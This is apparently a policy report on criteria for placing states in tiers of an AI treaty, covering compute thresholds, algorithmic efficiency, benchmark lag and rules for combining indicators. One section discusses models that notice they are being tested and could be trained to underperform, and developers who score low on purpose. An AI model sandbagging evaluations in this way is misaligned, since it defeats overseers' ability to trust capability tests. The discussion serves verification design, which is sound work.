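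A model's results on tests of dangerous abilities can differ sharply from its results on general tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that China's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the same model was far behind the leading American ones in cyber tests, and suggested distillation as a possible reason. A treaty would therefore place China close to the frontier if it used a general index, and further back if it used a cyber test.

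For a treaty, underrating a model is more worrying than overrating it. Epoch cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. A state whose only strong model was built for hacking would therefore look harmless on the general index. Epoch publishes a separate cyber index, which includes benchmarks that the general one leaves out.

These tests are still small. CAISI's cyber estimate for Kimi K3 relies on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks. If a model solves half of 41 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about ±15 percentage points. That precision is good enough for a warning, but would be hard to defend as the basis for a state's tier.

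### Months behind the frontier

The lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching some score and the state's own model reaching it. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months, which matches a comparison by Epoch AI with data to December 2025. From 2023 on, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 range from about four months to nine:

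- CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.
- A Mozilla report also arrived at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
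- The Decoder cites a British government institute's range of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.
- The newest figure, from 27 November, is in Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*: up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. It describes how far Chinese models may fall behind, so it is a warning more than a measurement.

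The September index data help explain the spread. The first American model to reach Kimi K3's score was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a lag of about four and a half months. But Kimi K3's score has an error range of about five points, so from that uncertainty alone, the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

The lag also fluctuates. On 15 July, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at a level that American models had passed seven months earlier. The release of Kimi K3 immediately cut the lag to four and a half months. By 1 September, no Chinese developer had released anything better, and the lag had grown back to six months. If the treaty drew its line at a six-month lag, China would have crossed it in July and returned to it within seven weeks, with no real change in what the country could do. France's position is steadier. Mistral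 Medium 3.5 came out sixteen months after an American model had reached its level, and no plausible error would bring France close to such a line.

Some accounts give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 are also about 3% apart on Epoch's index, but percentages have no meaning on that index. Epoch could subtract 100 from every score without changing any comparison between models, and the gap would become 8%. A treaty should therefore state gaps in points or months.

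A deeper objection is that a lag depends on what the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They distinguish China's home-grown capability, which comes from its own chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. The derived part would presumably slow along with its source, while the home-grown part would keep growing. A state seven months behind could therefore overtake a leader that paused or stall soon after the pause, depending on how much of its capability is home-grown. The lag does not show which would happen, and this matters a great deal for a treaty whose top tier limits training.

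### Worn-out benchmarks and models that suspect a test

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for fixing real software faults, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Newer benchmarks lose their value too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a set of tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. The makers of the tasks had predicted, using data to April 2026, that time horizons of this kind could exceed seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the tasks within the year, and its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

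A composite index can remain useful because Epoch can add new benchmarks as old ones stop distinguishing between models. A treaty that named a particular benchmark would need an amendment every couple of years. The composite still needs a steady supply of hard new tests, which someone has to write and keep secret.

Developers tune their models to benchmarks for commercial reasons. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively, which would mean the gap between open and closed models is larger than it looks. Under a treaty, a developer whose government wanted to stay in a lower tier would have an incentive to score low instead. The easiest way to do that is to put little effort into the test, such as by giving the model poor tools or little time to reason. A government laboratory with no customers could keep this up, but a company that sells its model couldn't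 do so for long, because customers would see what the model can do.

The model may also behave differently during a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 report on the model's testing, Anthropic noted that the model's output sometimes included remarks that it might be in a test. Such remarks do not show that a model held back. But if a model can detect tests, its developer could train it to do worse on them, and testers could no longer trust a low score. A high score is much harder to fake, so capability tests are better evidence for moving a state up a tier than for keeping it in a lower one.

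### Models that outsiders have not seen

All of these figures describe models that testers could use. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no score. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch's index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and those scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A state's actual capability could be several months ahead of what public scores show. The error would be largest for states whose developers keep their best models private, and those are probably the states that most need watching. A treaty could require developers to submit a model for testing once they start using it internally, but testers would depend on developers to disclose that the model exists.

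### A trigger at an index score of 205

A proposal from November 2026 would require spending on safety at an index score of 205. Such a duty might resemble one option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a separate plan for American companies. Under that option, companies would devote a minimum share of their computing power, for example 25%, to transparent safety work.

If the score of 205 is on Epoch's scale, it is about 43 points above Claude Fable 5's score. At 14 points a year, the most capable models would reach 205 around the middle of 2029. If progress slowed to the 6 points a year seen before reasoning models, they would reach it in 2033. The trigger handles this uncertainty well because the duty would take effect when models reach that capability, not on a fixed date.

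It depends on other assumptions that are harder to accept. Testers would need benchmarks that can tell a model at 200 from one at 205, and no benchmark has yet been tried on a model that capable. The scale would have to keep its meaning as it is recalculated over 43 points. The parties would also have to know today roughly what a model at 205 can do, and they can only guess how dangerous it would be. If five points still doubled the time horizon, it would handle tasks about 360 times as long as Claude Fable 5 can, far longer than METR can now measure.

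### Developing, hosting or using a model

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights (its trained parameters) in late July 2026. As Axios noted, companies and governments could then adapt the model and run it on their own systems. Even a state with no AI developers could then have a model that scores 157, higher than any model that existed before March 2026. The treaty therefore has to define when a state counts as having a capability.

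Suppose the best model developed by State M's companies scores 152 when the frontier is at 162, which puts it about nine months behind. One of State M's ministries downloads a model that scores 157, and a foreign company runs a frontier model in a data centre on State M's territory. State M's capability is then 152 if the treaty counts models its companies develop, 157 if it counts models under the state's control, and 162 if it counts every model on its territory.

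Counting the models a state uses would barely help sort states, because every government with a few servers can download the same model. Almost every state would therefore score at least 157. Once frontier models passed a fixed threshold, states could pass it by downloading a model within about four months, on Epoch's average. Counting the models a state hosts separates states better, and hosting a model is a good reason for duties to protect its weights from theft. But a host state may have no say over how the foreign company builds or tests its models, and a count of chips by territory already includes those in the data centre.

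A capability indicator is best based on the models developed in a state, because that state can order their developers to test them, delay them or keep their weights private. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor its government can recall them, so duties that apply before release matter most.

Adapted models need a separate rule. If a company in State M trained the downloaded model further and reached 158, State M should not count as a developer at 158 on that score alone. The treaty could count an adapted model only if it clearly beats the model it started from. Epoch's error ranges are about five points wide, so a one-point gain is too small to detect. A five-point gain would equal about four months of frontier progress and would be a fair sign of real ability in State M.

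Even a well-attributed score doesn't measure how many copies of a model a state can run. A small state and State M could both run the downloaded model, which scores 157, but the small state might run only a few dozen copies at once, while State M, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, could run far more. That difference appears only in their compute stocks.

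## Setting the threshold and keeping it current

Once the parties have chosen an indicator, they need to set a threshold for it. They can use a fixed number, such as the 1 million H100-equivalents in State M's treaty. They can set the threshold relative to others, as a share of the world's computing power or a distance from the frontier. Or they can index it, which means publishing a formula that changes the number over time.

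The choice matters a great deal because computing power is growing fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, faster than the nine-month doubling that Epoch AI reports for new capacity.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. If countries other than the United States and China still hold about 18% of that, they have about 8 million between them, so at most seven or eight of them could have passed a fixed threshold of 1 million. The number is probably much smaller because their shares are unequal.

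That group would grow quickly. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents that doubles its stock every nine months reaches a million in two and a half years, and one with 10,000 gets there in five. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts similar growth in AI models, from about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The number of states would rise more slowly than the number of models, since many of the models would come from the same few countries.

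Whether this growth is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. A million H100-equivalents can train a model at least as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, no matter how many other states have that much compute. But the treaty would need enough inspectors for every state above the threshold.

If the Tier 3 threshold were 5% of the world total, or about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, the United States and China would be above it, and possibly no other state. State M, with 0.9%, would never graduate if the world total also doubled every nine months, because its share would stay the same. After three years the threshold would be about 35 million, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025, and a state with 30 million would still be below Tier 3.

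Setting the threshold as a share also makes each state's tier depend on what others build. As 何 reported, the American share of new computing power is rising, so other countries' combined share can shrink while their stocks grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. China could therefore fall below the 5% threshold while still adding chips, and American export controls would have helped release it from inspection.

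For training runs, Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would let a regulator plan its staffing. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. State M's run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be above it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be well below it, although it performs about as well as Grok 4. Few other states would have a run above the threshold, since the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute on Poleg's dashboard.

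Relative thresholds seem reasonable for duties that depend on how a state compares with others, such as contributions to the treaty's budget. They are a poor basis for inspections because they always exempt the states that are behind, even when those states pass a capability level that everyone once considered dangerous.

### The numbers in published proposals

The four proposals with numerical limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison all use fixed numbers. The table converts their cluster limits to H100-equivalents at the 16-bit rate.

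| Proposal | Oversight of training from (FLOP) | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Oversight of clusters from (H100-equivalents) | Ban on clusters above (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10²⁵ | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Aguirre (*Keep the Future Human*) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

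Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold for their ban slightly below the compute used to train the best models of August 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, and that the treaty needs a buffer against better algorithms. As a precedent for setting a limit below existing practice, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

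The proposed monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to use that much compute by accident and models trained with that much have appeared harmless so far. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them.

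A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, by contrast, would prohibit only the next step up in scale. Grok 4 took about half that much compute, so every publicly known model would remain legal. The thousandfold difference therefore seems to come mainly from a policy disagreement over whether to stop near the 2025 level or leave room for larger models under licence.

The size of current models also seems to influence where proposals set the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 to regulate training from 10²¹ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote, starts licensing at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold.

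### Why a fixed training threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses an estimate of about 3 for *g*. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years, so a state could develop it while staying far below a threshold of 10²⁶.

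Threefold a year now looks too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence from February 2026, gives its author's best guess as about tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. At that rate, the same ability would take only 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* came out later, in October 2026, but relies on earlier estimates. One is that the cost of running open-weight models, rather than training them, fell 3.22× a year. Another, from 2024, is that the compute needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months.

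Two other estimates are from December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of about 6×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the Scher draft, looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. The 60× in its title is a weighted average, and the median is about 16×.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after two years for an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP |
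|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of pretraining | 2.7× | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2.8 × 10²² |

Epoch AI's 80% interval for the annual fall in required compute runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so the requirement after two years could be from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²² FLOP. Unpublished training figures and short-lived benchmarks explain much of the spread. Some of the lines researchers fit to a handful of models imply a fall of 30,000× a year, which is not credible.

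The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help large runs more than small ones. If that is right, a state that trains small models benefits less than the headline rate implies, and progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. The finding extrapolates from very small experiments, though, and Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Much of that data comes from stronger models, and a state that is catching up can use it too.

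A threshold tied to the largest training run rises when it should fall. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.25 × 10²⁷ in two years. Over the same period, on the tenfold estimate, the compute needed to match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall to 5 × 10²³.

The same drift affects a threshold on compute stock, because a state needs fewer chips to train a given model in a given time. State M's run used 50,000 H100s for 100 days. Two years later, 500 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time. An index that lowers the stock threshold at the same rate would bring State M's graduation forward by several months:

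| Tier 3 threshold | Today (H100-equivalents) | After two years | State M graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about month 12 |
| 5% of the world total | 2,200,000 | 14,000,000 | never |
| Indexed, falling threefold a year | 1,000,000 | 111,000 | between months 5 and 6 |
| Indexed, falling tenfold a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | between months 3 and 4 |

### What a lower threshold costs

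With the index at 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would work in many countries that have never trained a large model, and the treaty would be much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They ask how well each task can be done as violations require less compute.

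Monitoring known chips remains feasible as sites get smaller, because inspectors can watch the chips individually and, as a last resort, shut a site down. Tracking new chips also remains fairly practical, since only a few companies can make them. Finding hidden facilities becomes impractical first, because a smaller site gives off less heat, draws less power and employs fewer people, and many more ordinary buildings resemble it. Detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

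This matters for classifying states as well as for catching violations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is 1% of a threshold of 1 million and would rarely change a state's tier. If the threshold were 10,000, that site alone would put a state in Tier 3, and classifications would depend on the facilities inspectors are least likely to find.

Scher and colleagues faced the same problem when setting their cluster limit. They chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to locate, although they accept that the treaty might eventually need a limit of 8. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that controlling compute would probably be infeasible if the trend reached the point where a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

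Barnett therefore argues that governments would have to limit research as well as training if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Limits on research could slow the fall in compute requirements. But governments would have to keep track of researchers and interview them about their work, and this monitoring would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much time research bans would gain.

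Their analysis does give the parties a good reason to start tracking chips early. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden stocks only when a state joins, and the parties can lower the threshold later with more confidence. This assumes that tracking works as designed. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only its technical feasibility, not commercial or political resistance to it.

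### Who changes the number, and when

The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to review it on a schedule. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for the parties to meet at least once a year, and a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. If requirements fall tenfold a year, a threshold that is right at one yearly review will be ten times too high by the next. Reviews every two months would keep the error to a factor of about 1.5. But diplomats would struggle to negotiate a new number six times a year, and a state just below the threshold would have a strong incentive to stall.

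A formula could lower the threshold without a meeting, but the parties would have to agree on the rate in advance. Epoch AI's interval implies a cut of anywhere from 4× to 2,500× over two years. The formula could instead use new measurements each year, but the estimates are so noisy that each change would need a cap. Otherwise, one unusual model could move a dozen states up a tier.

A technical committee can weigh conflicting evidence. Domestic rules already delegate threshold updates. The EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office update the Act's threshold, and President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce the same task. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It sets the same training limits as the Scher draft and lets a technical secretariat change them. Whether states would accept such changes as binding is a separate legal question.

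A committee could also have better data than outside researchers. Under the Scher draft, developers must report every run above 10²² FLOP and hand over the trained model on request. The technical body could test those models to measure how much compute a given ability now takes. The committee's weakness is political, since the draft lets either the United States or China veto a lasting change.

The best arrangement is probably a yearly review with a formula as the default. If the parties can't agree on a new threshold, it falls to a third of its current level, so deadlock doesn't freeze it. The committee can propose a larger cut if its tests support one. A threefold cut is cautious. If the threshold should fall tenfold a year, it will be about three times too high after the first year. But a tenfold default would bring many states into Tier 3 based on a guess.

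State M would pass the million mark around the first review, but a state that starts with 150,000 H100-equivalents and grows at the same rate would have only 378,000. A default cut to 333,000 would move the smaller state into Tier 3 about a year earlier than a fixed threshold would. The default also needs a floor, perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents, so that one hidden site of 10,000 can't easily decide a state's tier. The third yearly cut would reach that floor, and after that the treaty could no longer offset better algorithms by lowering the chip threshold.

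## Combining several indicators into one decision

Once the chip threshold reaches its floor, the parties need other indicators to identify states that do more with fewer chips. The indicators will sometimes conflict, so the parties also need a rule for combining them into one decision.

Suppose State M's treaty adds two thresholds to the existing one of 1 million H100-equivalents: a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the best model developed in the state. State M has already passed the training threshold with a run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its best model scores 152. If that score rises 14 points a year, as the frontier does, it will reach 160 in about seven months.

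| Rule | A state enters Tier 3 when | State M enters |
|---|---|---|
| Any | one indicator reaches its threshold | today |
| Minimum number | at least two of the three do | about month 7 |
| All | all three do | about month 12 |
| Weighted score | a weighted average of the three reaches a single cut-off | depends on the weights |

The "all" rule can leave out an obvious candidate. In Epoch AI's September data, China's best model scored 157.3, so China would have stayed out of Tier 3 despite having millions of H100-equivalents.

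### How errors combine

An indicator can miss a state that should graduate or wrongly flag one that should not. Suppose each of the three indicators misses 20% of the states that should graduate and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely.

The "any" rule misses a state that should graduate only if all three indicators miss it, which happens in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. But a single false reading is enough to move a state up, so the rule wrongly flags 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the states that should not graduate. The "all" rule wrongly flags only 0.1³ = 0.1% of those states, but it misses 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the states that should graduate.

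The "two of three" rule misses a state when at least two indicators miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. The probability of a wrongful flag is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Both are lower than the 20% and 10% for a single indicator.

Suppose 30 states are close enough to the thresholds for their graduation to be in doubt, and 10 of them should graduate. The "any" rule would graduate practically all 10, but also about five states that should not graduate. The "all" rule would miss about five of the 10 and wrongly graduate none. On average, the "two of three" rule would miss one and wrongly graduate one at most.

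These gains depend heavily on the indicators being independent, which is unlikely for AI. If a state hides a data centre, the chip stock will omit its chips, the logs will omit its training runs, and testers may never see the models it produces. Wrongful flags can also share a cause. If one foreign company builds a cluster and trains a model on it, this would raise both the host state's chip stock and its largest training run, which is enough to move the host up a tier under "two of three".

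The table shows what happens if a common cause makes all three indicators right or wrong together half the time, and their errors are independent the rest of the time.

| Rule | Missed (independent) | Wrongly flagged (independent) | Missed (half shared) | Wrongly flagged (half shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |
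| All | 48.8% | 0.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% |

Each rule loses much of its strength. The "any" rule now misses one state in ten instead of one in 125, and the "all" rule wrongly flags fifty times as many states as before. If the indicators always erred together, every rule would perform like a single indicator. Drawing on different kinds of evidence, such as customs records, developers' logs and tests of models, therefore helps more than adding a fourth way of counting chips.

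The calculation also assumes that states don't respond to the rule. Under "all", a government can stay out of Tier 3 by keeping whichever indicator is easiest to control below its threshold, for example by stopping every training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has to keep two indicators below their thresholds under "two of three", and all three under "any". This is a good reason to avoid "all", even if its low rate of wrongful flags makes it easier to negotiate.

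### Conditions with substitutes

A treaty can also combine "any" and "all" in one rule. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) does this for "gatekeepers", large platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
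- It provides the same platform service in at least three member states.
- That service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three years.

The conditions aren't weighted, so 200 million users can't make up for a presence in only two countries. However, market value can substitute for turnover, which is how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, qualified. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, a law firm's account of the case, notes that ByteDance was the only gatekeeper below the turnover threshold. The company objected that its market value came largely from China, but the EU's General Court upheld the designation in 2024. The objection has some merit, because the turnover test counts only EU business while market value reflects business worldwide.

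An AI treaty could use substitutes to deal with chips that companies move abroad. It could require a million H100-equivalents either on a state's territory or owned by its companies, together with some evidence of frontier development. In month 12, State M would meet the first condition with 1,008,000 on its territory, even though its companies own only 898,000. Each substitute makes the tier harder to avoid but increases the chance of flagging a state wrongly.

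The Act's other conditions can still exclude a company that regulators consider important. In June 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers although they miss the numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The threshold of 45 million monthly end users suits a social network better than a service that sells mostly to companies.

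The Commission could act because the Act lets it designate a company below the thresholds on broader grounds, including customer lock-in and advantages from data. This route is much slower than designating a company that meets the thresholds, for which the Commission has 45 working days once it has complete information. It opened the cloud investigation on 18 November 2025, according to 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*. It planned the final designation for November 2026, according to Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären*. State M's compute stock would more than double in that time.

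### Weighted scores

To build a weighted score, designers have to put the indicators on a common scale, choose weights and decide how to combine the results. Walheer, an economist at the University of Liège, points out that there are several alternative methods for each step.

Bank regulators have the most developed example of combining indicators. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, an international standard, identifies banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category has a weight of 20%.

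| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 10%, liabilities 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system 6.67%, liabilities within it 6.67%, securities outstanding 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody 6.67%, payments 6.67%, underwriting 3.33%, trading volume 3.33% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 6.67%, assets without a reliable market price 6.67%, trading and available-for-sale securities 6.67% |

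The common scale is a bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent):

indicator score = bank's amount / total for the sample × 10,000

A bank with 3% of total exposures scores 300 for size. If it has 1% of the total in each of the other four categories, it scores 100 in each, and its overall score is (300 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 140. The cut-off is 130, so this bank makes the list because of its size. Banks above the cut-off are sorted into bands of 100 points. Those in the lowest band must hold extra capital equal to 1% of their risk-weighted assets, and those in the next band 1.5%. An error near the boundary between these bands therefore changes a bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point. For State M, an error near the Tier 3 boundary would determine whether it has to accept inspectors.

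Equal weights didn't work quite as the Committee intended. In 2013 it found that the substitutability category had too much influence on the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody or underwriting, so it capped the category at 500 points. Because the category counts for a fifth of the total score, it can now add at most 100 points, which isn't enough on its own to pass the cut-off of 130. The Committee wanted to find a way to remove the cap at its next review, but the cap still applies. The Committee has also moved half of underwriting's weight, which was 6.67% in an older version of the standard on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), to trading volume.

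Scoring each bank by its share of a total causes a further problem, because a bank's score can change when only other banks' holdings do. Figures in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* show that the sample's holdings of assets without a reliable market price fell from €658 billion in 2014 to €387 billion in 2017. A bank that held a steady €20 billion of such assets would have gone from 304 points to 517 on that indicator, adding about 14 points to its overall score. Correcting one bank's data also changes every bank's score.

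Climate researchers proposed a simpler sum. For a treaty to follow the Kyoto Protocol, den Elzen, Berk and Lucas (2004), in *Simplified Multi-Stage and Per Capita Convergence*, designed three stages: no emission targets, then limits on the growth of emissions, then absolute cuts. A country's first move depended on its capability-responsibility index:

index = income per head (thousands of euros, adjusted for local prices) + emissions per head (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent)

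In 1995 the United States scored 54 on the index (28 + 26), the region that includes China scored 7 (3 + 4), and South Asia scored 4 (2 + 2). One variant used the index for both moves, with cut-offs of 5 and 12 for a strict climate goal and 12 and 20 for a looser one.

Adding euros to tonnes makes the weights depend on the choice of units. Counting income in units of €500 instead of €1,000 would double its weight, even if nothing changed in any country. Den Elzen and his co-authors accept that the index should in principle have a common scale or explicit weights. They kept one-to-one weights because the results looked satisfactory, partly because the index roughly reproduced the existing list of industrialised countries in the UN's climate convention. That is a sensible check on a ranking, but it means the designers judged the weights partly by whether they produced the expected list.

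Small changes in the cut-off could also move a region's start date by decades. Under the looser goal, Northern Africa would have taken on its first targets in 2025 with a cut-off of 10, in 2040 with 12 and in 2055 with 15. The study found that required emission cuts depended as much on the exact numbers as on which of its three designs governments chose. Den Elzen, Berk and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-stage*, still considered the index a balanced way to decide when developing countries should take on their first targets, but governments never adopted it.

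### What a composite hides

In the climate index, a low income can offset high emissions. Under the strict goal, a threshold based on emissions alone would have brought Southern Africa into the final stage in 2030, but the combined index delayed this until 2060. That can be fair in a climate treaty, since a poor country has less money to spend on cutting emissions. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI, because a domestic shortage of chips doesn't make a dangerous model safe to release.

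If State M's treaty used a simple average, it could put a state with no AI developers in Tier 3 and leave a frontier developer in Tier 2. Suppose the average combines the compute stock and the largest run, each divided by its threshold, with the model's score, counted as its progress from 130 to 160, and a state enters Tier 3 when the average reaches 1. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a largest run of 10²⁵ FLOP and a model that scores 160 would get (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.4 and stay in Tier 2. A state that hosts 3 million H100-equivalents for foreign advertising companies, with no AI developers and no large training runs, would get (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1 and be in Tier 3.

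A cap like Basel's would solve the problem of the advertising host. But if each indicator could contribute at most 1, the average would reach 1 only when all three passed their thresholds. That is equivalent to the "all" rule, so the frontier developer would still be in Tier 2.

State M's result depends on technical choices that few ministers would notice. Its three values are 0.4, 1.7 and 0.73, which average 0.94, so it stays in Tier 2. If the formula instead divided the raw model score by 160, the third value would be 0.95 and the average 1.02, putting State M in Tier 3. Neither version is more correct, because the zero on Epoch's index is arbitrary.

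Governments would have good reason to fight over the weights. State M's score falls from 0.94 to 0.81 if compute stock gets half the weight and the other indicators a quarter each, and rises to 1.13 if the largest run gets half. Ordinary thresholds are political too. Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement* describes how the turnover and market-value figures in the Digital Markets Act came out of the fourth round of talks between the European Parliament and member states. But a government would find a weight of 25% much harder to defend at home than a limit of a million chips.

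Adding indicators can prolong negotiations. In a debate over which countries should pay for climate finance, Germanwatch (2024) lists debt, the cost of capital and vulnerability to climate change among the factors that income and emissions leave out. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make similar cases for including talent, data or energy supply.

A composite also makes it hard for a state to see why its class changed. The Basel Committee publishes the totals, cut-offs and individual indicators so that banks can work out their own scores, but the official explanations are brief. The Financial Stability Board, which publishes the yearly list, attributed the three changes of band in 2025 largely to the complexity of the banks' activities (FSB, 2025). 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports the same main cause for 2026, when BNP Paribas moved up and Japan's MUFG moved down. A state in MUFG's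 position would want to know whether its own figures had changed or other states' had. Publishing the full data would answer that, but some governments would regard their chip counts as secret.

A treaty could instead keep the indicators separate. Brookings' *Making emissions count in country classifications* uses a three-by-three grid of income and emissions per head. India, Indonesia and China are all middle-income countries, but they fall in different boxes because their emissions are 2.8, 7.7 and 10.4 tonnes per head. In an AI treaty, a state's chips could determine its inspection duties, and its models could determine its testing duties. A state that hosts many chips for advertising would then accept inspectors, while a state that develops frontier models would submit them for testing. But nine combinations are harder to negotiate than three tiers, and a state could bargain over each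 set of duties separately.

### Compute first, then capability

A two-step rule first uses compute, an early measure, to decide which states to examine. It then uses capability, a more direct measure, to decide whether those states graduate.

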